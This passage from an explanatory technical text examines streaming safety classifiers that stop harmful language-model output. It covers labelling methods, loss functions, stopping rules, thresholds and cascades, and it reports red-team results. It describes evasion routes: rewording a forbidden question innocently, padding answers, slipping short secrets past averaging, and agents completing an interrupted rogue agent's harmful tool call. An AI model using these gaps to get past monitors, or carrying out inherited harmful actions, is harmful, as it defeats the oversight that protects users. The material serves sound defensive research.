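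General knowledge also inflates the scores. Although the instructions for writing a rubric warned that general or educational terms seldom belong in it, Sharma and colleagues found that rubrics sometimes failed to separate common knowledge from the specific information that would help someone do harm. Some participants exploited this by replacing the forbidden question with an innocent-sounding one, or by asking for very long answers likely to touch on many topics. One such answer covered 8 of 12 topics, compared with 10 for an unguarded answer, but the team read it and judged it less useful for the harmful purpose.

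A rubric that gives points for common knowledge makes critical disclosure appear to happen too early. Suppose the bakery's rubric also listed flour, butter, sugar and egg, for 18 items in total. Sentence three would then score four points without revealing anything, and an answer would reach half the total at about token 110 instead of 120. A classifier that stopped the answer at token 115 would wrongly appear to have acted too late. Conversely, if the rubric omits the one detail an expert lacks, the answer seems safe for longer than it is.

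An evaluator who trusts the rubric can use it to find critical disclosure directly, by grading the first 20 tokens of an answer, then the first 40, and so on until the score reaches the threshold. A truncation test grades only the prefix that ends where the classifier would have stopped the answer. For either method, the evaluator should report results at several thresholds, because the deadline could be 45 tokens under one and 80 under another.

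### When a program reads the answer

Many answers now go to other software instead of a person. A model working as an agent writes tool calls, which are structured instructions telling a program to do things such as send an email or delete a file. A person can learn something from half a recipe, but a program normally does nothing with an incomplete tool call, such as a money transfer order that breaks off before the amount.

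A harmful call therefore reaches critical disclosure at its last token, so the system can collect the whole call and run it only if a classifier passes it. The classifier sees the complete instruction, and the wait bothers nobody because no one is reading along. But an answer with three calls has three such deadlines, and a stop during the third comes too late for the first two if the program has already run them.

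The checkpoint prevents only the harm a tool call would do by running. Huang and colleagues list the contents of tool calls as one place where an outsider may see private data. If a chatbot shows its calls on the screen, a customer's address in one of them is visible even if the call never runs. There is also no checkpoint when a program acts on unfinished output. If a program runs a script line by line as it arrives, each line takes effect as soon as it is finished.

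Another agent could also read an interrupted message and complete the harmful task. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, tested this with 20 invented office and technical tasks, in areas such as refunds and software releases. For each task, a language model with weakened refusals wrote the beginning of a forbidden piece of work. This record contained the request, the agent's reasoning, two harmless lookup calls and, at the end, a harmful call that had not yet run. A second agent received the record as its own history and was told only to continue. A protected log recorded whether it then carried out the forbidden action.

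In one experiment, Wu and colleagues passed on only the first 25, 50 or 75 percent of the first agent's output. Ordinary text could break off in the middle of a sentence, as it would if a connection failed. If the cut fell inside a tool call, they kept the whole call, so the real shares averaged about 28, 53 and 75 percent. They tested two Chinese models, versions of GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4, with one run for each task and cut:

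| Share of the record passed on | GLM: forbidden action carried out | DeepSeek: forbidden action carried out |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 50% | 4 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 75% | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 100% | 8 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

For both models, the complete record caused far more harm than any part of it. Harm did not rise steadily with the amount of text. GLM acted on half of the record in four of 20 tasks and on three-quarters of it in one of 20, but with so few tasks this difference could easily be chance.

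Where the record was cut off seems to have mattered more than how much text was left. All six harmful GLM cases with a partial record were among the 22 whose records ended with a complete tool call. GLM never carried out the forbidden action in the other 38 cases, whose records ended in unfinished reasoning or text. If the six harmful cases had been distributed at random among the 60, the chance that all six would be among those 22 would be about 1 in 670. The true odds are less extreme because each task appears three times.

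Wu and colleagues suggest that a fully formed action commits the next agent more strongly than a longer but unfinished plan. That fits the jump at 100 percent, where the harmful call is present, but it fits the partial records less well. The harmful call came last, and keeping calls whole lengthened these records very little, so nearly all of the complete calls in them must have been harmless look-ups. DeepSeek also received complete calls in about as many cases and never acted on them.

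DeepSeek's zeros are weaker evidence of safety than they appear. In 22 of its 60 partial cases the agent ran out of time, and in the other 38 it ended without resolving the task. It never completed the task safely, whereas GLM did so in 14 cases. A longer time limit or a clearer instruction might have changed the result.

The experiment also used records that a modified model wrote for it, and real agents' mistakes may look different. Wu and colleagues did not vary the length of the record separately from the kind of text at the cut. Until someone does, an operator has some reason to interrupt a rogue agent before it completes a call, but doesn't know what percentage of its message is safe to let through.

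## How a classifier scores an unfinished answer

In a streaming system, the classifier takes the place of the vessel's pressure sensor. Unlike the sensor, which measures existing pressure, the classifier may also have to account for text the model has not written yet.

A classifier trained only on complete answers is bad at scoring unfinished ones. Li and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5, an open language model from Alibaba, to sort complete answers into harmful and harmless. It wrongly flagged about 7 percent of harmless answers when it judged only the complete text, but 37 percent when it judged each answer again after every new token. The repeated checks gave it more chances to make a mistake, but they can't be the whole explanation, because a monitor that Li and colleagues trained for unfinished text wrongly flagged only about 2 percent under the same checks.

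### Two answers with the same beginning

Suppose two customers write to Marlow's bakery. The chatbot gives one of them the secret recipe. The other has an egg allergy, and the chatbot's reply opens with the same three sentences, which end by listing the flour, butter, sugar and egg, before it advises against the biscuits. A trainer labels the complete recipe answer harmful (1) and the complete allergy answer harmless (0). A classifier that sees only the answers receives identical text for the first 60 tokens, so it has to give both answers the same scores there, although their labels differ.

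Classifiers usually learn by minimising a loss called cross-entropy. For an answer with label y and a predicted probability of harm p, it is

loss = −y ln p − (1 − y) ln(1 − p)

At each token of the shared beginning, the two answers together add −ln p − ln(1 − p) to the loss, where p is the classifier's score. This sum is smallest at p = 0.5. A score of 0.1 would describe the harmless opening better, but it gives a loss of 2.41 instead of 1.39. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes the successor to Anthropic's first system, treats this push towards 0.5 as a core difficulty of streaming classification.

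The figure of 0.5 comes from pairing one harmful answer with one harmless answer. If a share q of the training answers with a certain beginning are harmful, the loss is smallest when the score p equals q. The score therefore estimates how often that beginning leads to a harmful answer in the training data, which can be far more often than in real use. About 44 percent of the answers in Li and colleagues' dataset are harmful, so an opening that is equally common in harmful and harmless answers would score 0.44. On a service where 100 answers in 100,000 are harmful, the correct score for the same opening would be 0.001.

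Whether a forecast is a fault depends on whether the operator wants the score to measure harm already in the text or harm likely to follow. The choice affects the detection delay, which is the number of tokens from harm onset to the decision to stop. In the recipe, harm onset is at token 61, so a decision at token 70 has a delay of 9, and a decision at token 45 has a delay of −16. A classifier that responds only to harm already present cannot have a negative delay except by mistake, whereas one that forecasts harm can.

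### Learning from a label for the whole answer

Several methods keep the single label for the whole answer and change the way the classifier learns from it.

The output classifier built by Sharma and colleagues is a language model with a value head, a small extra layer that produces a raw score z at every token. The sigmoid function σ converts z into a probability between 0 and 1. The training loss compares the prediction at every token with the label of the whole answer:

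loss = λ × next-token loss + sum over all tokens t of cross-entropy(y, p_t)

The first term continues to train the classifier to predict text, which helps prevent overfitting, and λ sets the term's weight.

If p_t is simply σ(z_t), the shared beginning pulls the score towards 0.5. Sharma and colleagues therefore moved gradually from the direct score to the highest score so far:

p_t = (1 − ω) × σ(z_t) + ω × (highest σ(z) up to token t)

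The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three-quarters of the way through training. The running maximum matches use in practice, where a later low score cannot undo a stop. It also penalizes early false alarms heavily, because one high score counts against a harmless answer at every later token.

Suppose the bakery's two answers are each 200 tokens long and share their first 60, after which the classifier tells them apart perfectly. Under the running maximum, a score of p in the shared part adds a loss of −ln p at each of the recipe's first 60 tokens and −ln(1 − p) at each of the allergy reply's 200 tokens. The total loss is smallest at p = 60/260, or about 0.23, compared with 0.5 without the running maximum. Sharma and colleagues found that the running maximum improved performance. They did not use it from the start because only the highest-scoring token then receives a correction, which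 can make training unstable.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate language model with a linear probe for part of the work. A language model computes thousands of internal numbers, called activations, for every token it writes. The probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. This adds almost no computation, because the guarded model has already computed the activations. For a 27-billion-parameter model from Google, a probe on all layers needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. But only someone who runs the guarded model can install a probe, because a customer who receives just the text cannot access the activations.

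To train the probe, Cunningham and colleagues first average the raw scores over the latest 16 tokens, so that one odd token cannot trigger a flag. They then weight the loss at each position by how harmful the averaged score z̄ is:

w_t = e^(z̄_t) / (sum of e^(z̄) over all positions)

loss = sum over t of w_t × cross-entropy(y, σ(z̄_t))

Suppose the averaged score is −4 (a 2 percent probability of harm) in the recipe's harmless opening and +4 (98 percent) in the rest. The opening carries about a hundredth of one percent of the total weight, so the probe receives almost no penalty for scoring it as harmless. If the averaged score in the allergy reply is −4 everywhere except for a single +4, that one position carries about 94 percent of the weight, so the probe receives a large penalty for a confident false alarm.

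On about 7,000 conversations from attack tests, combining averaging and weighting let fewer attacks through than either change alone or the running maximum. This does not mean the probe reacts earlier, because the test counted a flag at any point in the answer as a success, and the loss for a harmful answer is low as long as the highest scores are correct, wherever they occur. Averaging can also add some delay.

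Anthropic argues that probes are harder to fool than other classifiers because an attacker can shape the text more easily than the activations behind it. The paper's evidence suggests only that a probe catches some different attacks. The probe's scores on attacks agreed less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores agreed with each other. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests.

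*Kelp* trains a classifier that keeps a running record of risk and updates it at every token from the guarded model's activations. Because token labels are missing, training treats the first 10 tokens as harmless and gives the last 10 the label of the whole answer. The paper argues that labelling only the final token would teach the classifier to be accurate at the end of the answer, and so to react late. Two further loss terms penalise changes in the score from one token to the next and discourage the score from falling after it has risen.

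These terms favour a single rise from harmless to harmful but do not determine where it occurs. A jump from 0 to 1 incurs the same penalty at token 20 as at token 180. The classifier has to infer the position from patterns across many answers. If harmful answers in the training data tend to turn harmful at a similar point, it may learn to rely on position instead of content.

A classifier that has learned to judge complete answers may already register harm token by token in its activations. *NExT-Guard* relies on this and uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the activations as a long list of features, of which only a few are active at a time. Some of these features correspond to recognisable topics, such as violence. The method records each feature's highest value in a set of safe and unsafe examples and calculates how well it separates them:

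s = (mean in unsafe examples − mean in safe examples) / (sum of the two standard deviations)

A feature with a mean of 3 in unsafe examples and 1 in safe ones, and a standard deviation of 0.5 in each, gets s = 2. The system keeps the best features, typically 32, and scores each new token by multiplying each feature's current value by its s and adding the results. The method requires a safe or unsafe label for each example, but not for each token. Features from an early layer of the network gave results about 20 points worse than features from a middle layer on F1, a combined measure of misses and false alarms with a maximum of 100.

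### Marking where the harm is

The other approach is to give the unfinished text its own labels. Li and colleagues first tried to find harmful words by comparing a censored and an uncensored version of the same model, and by asking a strong language model to point them out. Neither method gave reasonable labels, so they had a language model mark each sentence as harmful or harmless, then counted every noun, verb and adjective in the harmful sentences as a harmful word. In answers that were harmful overall, this labelled roughly a third of the words as harmful.

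The rule avoids labelling "the" and "of" as harmful, but it is crude. In the recipe's fourth sentence, it would mark "bakers", "butter" and "pan" as well as the verb "brown", although only the browning is secret. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the rule may miss harm that depends on more complex meaning.

Their monitor learns from these token labels and from the label of the whole answer together:

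loss = α × token loss + (1 − α) × whole-answer loss + β × logic loss

The last term enforces a rule of logic: if the answer as a whole is harmful, at least one token must be. With a predicted probability h that the whole answer is harmful, and k as the highest score of any token, it is

logic loss = −ln(1 − h + h × k)

If h is 0.9 and no token scores above 0.1, the loss is 1.66. If one token reaches 0.9, the loss falls to 0.09. In the opposite mismatch, where the whole answer looks harmless (h = 0.1) but one token scores 0.9, the loss is only 0.01, so the token labels alone have to discourage that kind of false alarm. Without this loss term, the largest version of the monitor caught 92 percent of harmful answers instead of 97 percent.

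The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes how Alibaba's Qwen team used language models to find the point where an answer turns harmful. The team cut each harmful answer after every token and had several models continue it from each cut. A token passed the first test if at least 85 percent of the completed texts were unsafe or controversial. This test alone would mark some harmless text, because models may continue an innocent opening in a harmful way. Another model therefore judged only the text up to the cut, with instructions not to guess what came next. The team found the first token that passed both tests and labeled it and every later token harmful.

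The resulting classifier, Qwen3Guard-Stream, is a language model with one output layer for the user's prompt and another for the answer. For each token of the answer, it estimates a severity level and a category of harm. The tokens in the shared beginning are labeled "safe" in both answers, so they cause no conflict in training. Because of the second test, the classifier also learns to detect harm that is already present. Even if the opening of the recipe nearly always led to the secrets, the tokens before the secrets would still be labeled "safe".

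In *SentGuard*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that a single token carries too little meaning for a stable decision. Their classifier judges the text at the end of each sentence, so it makes 10 decisions on the recipe instead of 200. It is a language model that writes out a verdict (safe, uncertain or unsafe), the type of harm and the strength of the evidence. They trained it first on complete conversations and then on a mixture of complete and partial ones, with four times as much weight on the partial ones. They cut unsafe answers short more often around the first unsafe sentence, where the verdict has to change.

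A classifier that judges whole sentences can't flag something early in a sentence until the sentence ends. The recipe's fourth sentence reveals the browned butter before it ends, and a door code would be complete before the classifier checked it. Yu and colleagues deal with this by holding back each sentence until the classifier has passed it.

### Predicting the rest of the answer

Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues also have models continue each unfinished answer, but they use the average result directly as the training target:

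target = (O_1 + O_2 + … + O_M) / M

Here O_m is a safety classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for the text completed by continuation m. Four language models each generate four continuations, so M is 16. If 12 of the 16 continuations of the recipe's second sentence revealed the secrets, the target at that point would be 0.75. At the final token, the target is the answer's actual label.

With this method, a beginning that leads to harm half the time should score 0.5. If the chatbot has written "The secret of our ginger biscuits is", nothing has leaked yet, but almost every continuation would leak something, so the target is close to 1. A common opening such as "The" gets a low target even when the rest of that answer is harmful. The same kind of cross-entropy loss that caused the earlier problem now trains the classifier to match these averages.

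The accuracy of the averages depends on the number of continuations and the models that write them. Sixteen samples give a rough estimate, typically off by about 0.12 when the true risk is 0.5. Kavumba and colleagues also warn that the models must not refuse so often that they hide the risk, or produce harmful text so readily that every opening looks dangerous. The forecast describes how those four models would continue an answer, and a different model under pressure from an attacker may continue it differently.

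The table shows how five methods would label the text at three points in the recipe, using the invented figure of 12 out of 16 for the second sentence.

| Labelling method | Sentence 2, on the taste | Sentence 5, on the spices | Sentence 10, on the tin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the label of the whole answer | Harmful | Harmful | Harmful |
| Mark parts of speech | Harmless | Nouns, verbs and adjectives harmful | Harmless |
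| Find the boundary | Harmless | Harmful | Harmful |
| Average the continuations | 0.75 | Close to 1 | Close to 1 |
| Fix the first and last 10 tokens | No label | No label | Last 10 tokens harmful |

The last column shows two meanings of "present harm". A method that labels individual words labels the sentence about the tin harmless because it reveals nothing, while a method that labels all the text up to that point labels it harmful because the recipe has already appeared. The second meaning is safer for stopping an answer, since a classifier that missed the recipe at first can still flag it later.

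A forecast can also help prevent false alarms. *FreoStream* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a token classifier that blocks the word "overdose" in a text about preventing overdoses. In the paper's system, when the token classifier flags the text, a version of the same model with additional training predicts a summary of what will follow, reasons about the text and its likely continuation, and gives its own verdict. The system blocks the answer only if both verdicts are unsafe.

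To train the second check, Wang and colleagues cut answers at random points and had GPT-4o predict the rest. They discarded predictions that did not fit the real continuation. On four sets of harmless requests about sensitive subjects, the check reduced the average share wrongly refused from 28.7 to 7.2 percent. The average success rate of attacks rose from 12.0 to 12.5 percent. Some rise is expected because the second check can cancel a flag but never add one.

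This kind of forecast cannot make detection earlier, because the model keeps generating the answer while the second check runs. If the check takes two seconds and the model generates 50 tokens per second, another 100 tokens appear in that time, more than the recipe's entire deadline of 80 tokens.

Wang and colleagues also used the reasoning examples to improve the token classifier. A gradient is the direction in which training should change a model's weights. They took only the part of the reasoning examples' gradient that lies along the safety gradient, g, and added it to g. Because that part is a multiple of g, the method as written changes the size of each training step, and reverses its direction only if the two gradients conflict strongly enough. It may help by giving more weight to examples on which the two kinds of training agree. Without this addition, the average attack success rate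 rose from 12.5 to 17.1 percent.

An early forecast matters most for content like the door code, which leaves almost no time to act after the onset. For the recipe, a reliable detector of present harm can stop the answer with most of the 80 tokens left, and it avoids stopping answers that only looked likely to become harmful.

### Reading the prompt as well

The bakery's two answers begin identically but respond to different questions, so a classifier that also reads the prompt can tell them apart from the first token. It can then score the recipe's opening higher without stopping the allergy reply. The classifier may also need the prompt to understand the answer. If a customer asks the chatbot to replace the name of each spice with a colour, the answer seems to be about colours unless the classifier has seen the request.

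In Anthropic's first system, the classifier that judged answers did not see the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate prompt and answer classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt and then judges the answer in that context as it grows. The exchange classifier cost about 50 percent more to run. Paid attackers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older design in 695,000 attempts, and two in the exchange classifier in 226,000. That is less than half as many per attempt, but with so few weaknesses found, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about a quarter of the time even if the two designs were equally weak. The exchange classifier also judged answers with a larger model than the older design used, so seeing the prompt may not account for the whole improvement.

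A classifier with access to the prompt can also rely on it too much. In Li and colleagues' dataset, about two-thirds of the answers to harmful prompts are harmful, compared with fewer than 2 percent of the answers to harmless prompts. A classifier that ignored the answers and called every reply to a harmful prompt harmful would be right 79 percent of the time. It would also react at the first token, so it would seem to predict harm very early. But it would cut off refusals of harmful requests and miss harmful answers to innocent-looking questions. A fair test of early detection therefore needs both kinds of answer. The dataset has 6,091 harmless answers to harmful prompts but only 160 harmful answers to harmless prompts.

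## From scores to a decision to stop

A classifier's scores have no effect until a rule turns them into a decision. For the pressure vessel, the logic solver compares the pressure with the trip point of 100 bar. Similarly, the simplest rule for text stops the answer at the first score that reaches a threshold.

Wei and colleagues give two examples with a threshold of 0.5. In a harmless discussion of 424 tokens, the score never rose above 0.0036, so the whole answer went out. The other answer, 236 tokens long, made ten politely worded suggestions for ridiculing someone. Its score climbed as the suggestions accumulated and first passed 0.5 at token 105, a formatting mark. By then, the reader had the first four suggestions. A lower threshold might have stopped the list sooner and still let the harmless discussion through, but one example doesn't show how high other harmless answers score.

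### One bad score among hundreds

Suppose a classifier wrongly scores a harmless token above the threshold with probability p, and these errors are independent of each other. The chance that it wrongly stops a harmless answer of T tokens is

1 − (1 − p)^T

| Error rate per token | 200 tokens | 600 tokens | 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 18% | 45% | 86% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2% | 6% | 18% |
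| 1 in 100,000 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 2% |

To wrongly stop only one in 1,000 answers of 600 tokens, the classifier could make no more than one error in about 600,000 tokens.

Itkin (2026), in *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, makes the same calculation for hallucinations (statements that a model makes up). To wrongly flag at most 1 percent of texts of about 120 tokens, a detector must have an error rate near 1 in 10,000 per token. An error rate of 1 percent per token would interrupt about 70 percent of those texts.

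A passage that confuses the classifier usually produces several high scores in a row, so real errors are not independent. If false flags come in runs of ten, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 tokens means one run per 10,000 tokens. The chance of wrongly stopping a 600-token answer then falls from 45 percent to about 6 percent. Because the error rate per token doesn't determine how many answers will be interrupted, operators need to count those too.

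### Waiting for more flagged tokens

A rule can require more than one high score. Qwen3Guard-Stream flags an answer only when two neighbouring tokens both look unsafe or controversial. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* calls this "debouncing", a term from electronics, where a circuit ignores the brief flickers of a switch. If errors were independent and occurred on 1 in 1,000 tokens, the rule would cut the share of 600-token answers wrongly stopped from 45 percent to 0.06 percent, while delaying correct stops by one token. The rule helps much less when errors tend to fall on consecutive tokens.

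Li and colleagues propose a rule called delay-k, which stops the answer once k tokens have scored above the threshold, even if they are not consecutive. They tested it on their Streaming Content Monitor with values of k up to 10. As k increased, precision, the share of flagged answers that were harmful, rose from about 0.84 to 0.98. Recall, the share of harmful answers that the monitor flagged, fell from about 0.99 to 0.91. Since about 44 percent of the answers in their dataset are harmful, these figures imply that false alarms fell from about 15 percent of harmless answers to 1.5 percent, while misses rose from 1 percent of harmful answers to 9 percent.

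Harmful answers are much rarer in ordinary use, so precision there would be far lower. If 100 answers in 100,000 were harmful, it would be roughly 6 percent with k = 10. Alibaba's *PGuard* (2026), which presents a rival classifier, reports that the same monitor stopped 1.5 percent of answers to simple instructions and 9.1 percent of answers from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The paper counts these stops as false alarms, so any harmful answers in WildChat would inflate the second figure.

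Delay-k also uses up part of the token deadline. If the monitor flags one token in three of a harmful passage, the tenth flag comes about 30 tokens after the onset. That is early enough for the recipe, which has a deadline of 80 tokens. A door code of five tokens is too short to get ten flags.

Long answers cause another problem, because the count never goes down. Suppose k is 3 and the monitor wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless tokens, with independent errors. It would wrongly stop about 2 percent of harmless 600-token answers but 32 percent of harmless 2,000-token answers. An operator who tests the rule only on short answers would miss this problem.

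### How many tokens an average costs

Averaging also keeps one odd score from ending an answer. Cunningham and colleagues train their probe on 16-token averages, but in use they switch to an exponential moving average, which needs to store only one number instead of the last 16 scores:

new average = (1 − α) × old average + α × new score

The weight α determines how quickly the average reacts. A common convention sets α = 2/(N + 1) to match a window of N tokens, which gives 2/17 for 16 tokens.

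Suppose the raw score has been −4 for a long time and jumps to +4 at harm onset. After n high scores, the average is

4 − 8 × (15/17)^n

It passes 0, a harm probability of 50 percent, at the sixth high score. It passes +2, a probability of 88 percent, at the twelfth. Other ways of averaging over about 16 tokens give different delays:

| Method | High scores needed to pass 0 | High scores needed to pass +2 |
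|---|---|---|
| No averaging | 1 | 1 |
| Exponential average, α = 2/17 | 6 | 12 |
| Plain average of the last 16 scores | 9 | 13 |
| Exponential average, α = 1/16 | 11 | 22 |

In the recipe, the harm begins at token 61, and the average with α = 2/17 passes +2 at token 72. This delay matters little because the chatbot is still writing about the browned butter. The door code's five high scores raise the average only to about −0.3. If harmless text follows, the average falls without passing 0, and the classifier misses the code. This slow response also makes averaging useful against errors, since a single false +4 moves the average only from −4 to about −3.1.

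Some classifiers carry information forward from earlier tokens, so their scores are already steadier. *PGuard* compares versions with and without such a memory on the answers that each version flagged. About 93 percent of the flagged answers contained at least 50 consecutive tokens with scores above 0.5 when the classifier had a memory based on moving averages, compared with 60 to 69 percent without memory. A rule that requires a long unbroken run of high scores would therefore miss more answers if the classifier judges each token separately.

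### Adding up the evidence

Statisticians have studied this kind of decision since the 1950s under the name quickest change detection. Observations follow one distribution until an unknown moment and another afterwards, and the aim is to notice the change quickly with few false alarms. The classic method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. It converts each score x into a piece of evidence and adds the pieces up, but never lets the total fall below zero:

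evidence = ln(probability of x in harmful text / probability of x in harmless text)

new total = max(0, old total + evidence)

The system stops the answer when the total reaches a threshold h.

Suppose a classifier gives only high and low scores, and that 60 percent of scores are high in harmful text and 10 percent in harmless text. A high score then adds ln(0.6/0.1) = 1.79 to the total, and a low score adds ln(0.4/0.9) = −0.81. With h = 5, the sequence high, high, low, high, high gives totals of 1.79, 3.58, 2.77, 4.56 and 6.36, so the system stops at the fifth token. After a single high score in harmless text, three low scores bring the total back to zero, so the old error no longer counts toward a stop, as it would with delay-k.

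If the two distributions are known and the observations are independent, no other rule has a shorter worst-case average delay for the same average time between false alarms. When false alarms are rare, the shortest possible delay is roughly

delay = ln(γ) / D

Here γ is the average number of harmless tokens between false alarms, and D is the average evidence from one harmful token. In the example, D is 0.6 × 1.79 − 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.75. Limiting false alarms to one per 600,000 harmless tokens therefore results in a delay of about 18 tokens. Making that limit ten times stricter adds only three more tokens.

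A learned classifier doesn't meet these conditions. Nobody knows the exact distribution of its scores on harmful text, which covers many subjects and changes as attackers try new methods. Neighbouring scores also depend on each other, so ten high scores in a row are weaker evidence than ten independent high scores.

Itkin measured how much this matters for hallucinations, using 2,700 texts and 33 measurements per token. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, the formula gives a minimum delay of 1.3 tokens. A cumulative sum that assumed bell-shaped distributions took about 41 tokens, while a simple linear classifier that didn't accumulate scores took 31. A cumulative sum over a neural network's scores took 11.5 tokens, but that figure includes only the hallucinations it caught, which were 24 percent of the total. When Itkin counted each miss as the maximum possible delay, the average delays were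 between 56 and 66 tokens.

Most of the improvement came from better scores. Replacing the linear classifier with a nonlinear one saved 12.9 tokens, and adding up its scores saved another 4.5. The passages averaged only about 11 tokens, which left little time to gather evidence. The method should work better on a long set of harmful instructions.

### Setting the threshold from harmless answers

An operator can set a threshold without knowing any distribution. Cao and colleagues run the classifier on n harmless streams and record the highest value that each one reaches, its running maximum. They sort these values from low to high and take as the threshold the one in position

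(n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

α is the share of harmless streams allowed to cross the threshold. With 112 streams and an α of 5 percent, the threshold is the 108th value. The method counts each stream once, however many high scores it contains, so it needs no assumption about errors within a stream. It works equally well for single scores, averages and cumulative sums.

The guarantee holds on average over many sets of test streams, so the rate for a single set can exceed the limit. With 112 streams and a limit of 1 percent, Cao and colleagues found that 3.5 percent of new harmless streams crossed the threshold. A stricter limit also requires more harmless streams. A limit of 0.05 percent requires at least 1,999, because with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list.

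The test streams must also resemble the traffic the classifier will monitor, in both length and subject. In *Run One, Get Two*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) set thresholds so that three classifiers flagged at most 5 percent of 1,703 safe answers. At the same thresholds, the classifiers flagged between 4.8 and 8.6 percent of safe answers from a held-out dataset.

They also measured the downside of a stricter limit, using the same 813 harmful answers as Kavumba and Wataoka. Qwen3Guard-Stream is a separate model, SingProbe is a probe on the guarded model's activations, and ToRA, their own design, reuses most of the guarded model's weights.

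| Classifier | Caught at 5% limit | Median delay | Caught at 1% limit | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream | 84.7% | 7 tokens | 61.0% | 17 tokens |
| SingProbe | 71.8% | 7 tokens | 48.5% | 12 tokens |
| ToRA | 83.6% | 5 tokens | 59.5% | 8.3 tokens |

The detection rates of all three classifiers fell by more than 20 percentage points, and the classifiers reacted later. Even a 1 percent limit on false alarms would be too loose for a large service, which could still interrupt 1,000 of every 100,000 harmless answers.

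### A cheap score and an accurate judge

These rules have to be strict because every false alarm ends someone's answer. The operator can relax them by using a low-compute score only to decide when to call a slower, more accurate model, the judge. A false alarm from this score then uses some computation, but the answer continues if the judge clears it. Like the second check that Wang and colleagues added, the judge can only cancel flags, so harmful text with a low initial score gets through.

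*PGuard* reports that its low-compute score flagged 0.215 percent of harmless answers to simple instructions. After the judge's review, the system blocked 0.056 percent of all these harmless answers. On a test with attack prompts, the judge improved the overall result only by removing false alarms.

Cunningham and colleagues built two cascades at Anthropic. In the earlier one, a small language model checked all traffic and passed about 10 percent to a model roughly three times its size. The small model accounted for about 77 percent of the cost because it had to read everything. The production design, which they described in January 2026, replaces it with the nearly free linear probe. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, also scores the exchange. The final score combines both:

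final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

A probe score of +3 and a classifier score of −4 combine to give −0.15, so a confident classifier can cancel the probe's alarm.

Cunningham and colleagues tried the design on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, without affecting users. The probe escalated about 5.5 percent of traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05 percent for refusal. The system added 3.5 percent as much computation as the older design with separate prompt and answer classifiers, while the earlier cascade added 27.8 percent as much. The earlier cascade had a slightly lower refusal rate, 0.036 percent, so the new system reduced computation but not refusals.

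Paid attackers made about 198,000 attempts against the production design and found one serious weakness. They made 569,000 against the earlier cascade and found five. At the earlier cascade's rate, 198,000 attempts would be expected to find one or two, so these numbers don't show which design is safer.

### Calling the judge on streamed video

Cao and colleagues tested how much protection a system loses when it calls the judge selectively. They used 599 streamed videos, 374 from unsafe prompts and 225 from harmless ones. The generator released each 81-frame video in seven chunks. The judge, a video language model, took 322 milliseconds per chunk. A small network computed the fast score from the generator's internal activations in 1.8 milliseconds. When the network flagged a chunk, the system held that chunk until the judge had decided.

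| Method | Harmful frames shown per unsafe video | Frames judged per harmless video | Detector time per video | Harmless videos stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 46.25 | 0 | 0 s | 0% |
| Judge on every chunk | 0.91 | 80.1 | 1.85 s | 1.8% |
| Judge when the cheap score is high | 2.35 | 5.3 | 0.56 s | 0.4% |
| Judge on random chunks | 37.20 | 4.8 | not given | 0.9% |
| Cheap score alone | 6.61 | 0 | close to 0 s | 4.4% |

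Calling the judge selectively let through 1.44 more harmful frames per unsafe video than calling it constantly, but the judge processed only a fifteenth as many frames of each harmless video. Random calls with a similar amount of judging failed to stop most of the harm, so the benefit came from choosing the right chunks.

Detector time fell by a factor of only 3.3 because unsafe videos, which trigger the judge more often, made up 62 percent of the test. On ordinary traffic, which is nearly all harmless, the saving should be closer to fifteenfold. When Cao and colleagues let the lightweight score trigger the judge more often, on 40.3 frames per harmless video, exposure fell to 0.91 frames, the same as with constant judging.

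They also compared the decision rules. When the low-compute score alone decided when to stop a video, and at most 1 percent of harmless videos could be interrupted, a cumulative sum cut exposure from 18.82 frames to 11.61. At a 5 percent limit, the rules performed about equally. With the judge, reacting to each score separately left 2.35 frames of exposure, compared with 2.43 for a cumulative sum and 2.67 for an exponential average. The threshold for calling the judge is low enough that the first harmful chunk usually crosses it, so adding up more evidence doesn't help.

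Longer videos were harder to protect. For videos with 21 chunks and 249 frames, exposure was 134.01 frames without protection, 2.09 with constant judging and 8.78 with selective calls. Lowering the threshold reduced exposure with selective calls to 3.76 frames, with 19.7 frames judged per harmless video.

The judge was also part of the automatic system that labelled frames as harmful, so the results could have been biased in favour of methods that used it. The main result held in 70 videos labelled by people instead, where exposure was 48.6 frames without protection, 1.2 with constant judging and 3.1 with selective calls.

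The unsafe prompts were easy to recognise. A filter that read only the prompt blocked 366 of the 374, and the other eight produced no harmful frames. The cascade is more useful when the prompt looks harmless, but it can also fail in that case. In another test, the request changed from harmless to unsafe partway through the video. Exposure was 10.93 frames without protection, 6.63 when the cascade called the judge selectively, and 1.48 when the judge checked every chunk. The generator's activations still reflected the harmless opening, so the score computed from them rose late and the cascade did not call the judge in time.

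## Stopping the text before it reaches the reader

In the slow design for the pressure vessel, the valve took 12 of the 14 seconds to close, and gas kept flowing in until it had shut. In a streaming system, the final element is the software that delivers tokens to the reader. The safety response is complete only when tokens stop reaching the reader, which can be well after the classifier's rule has triggered a stop.

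### From the flag to the last token

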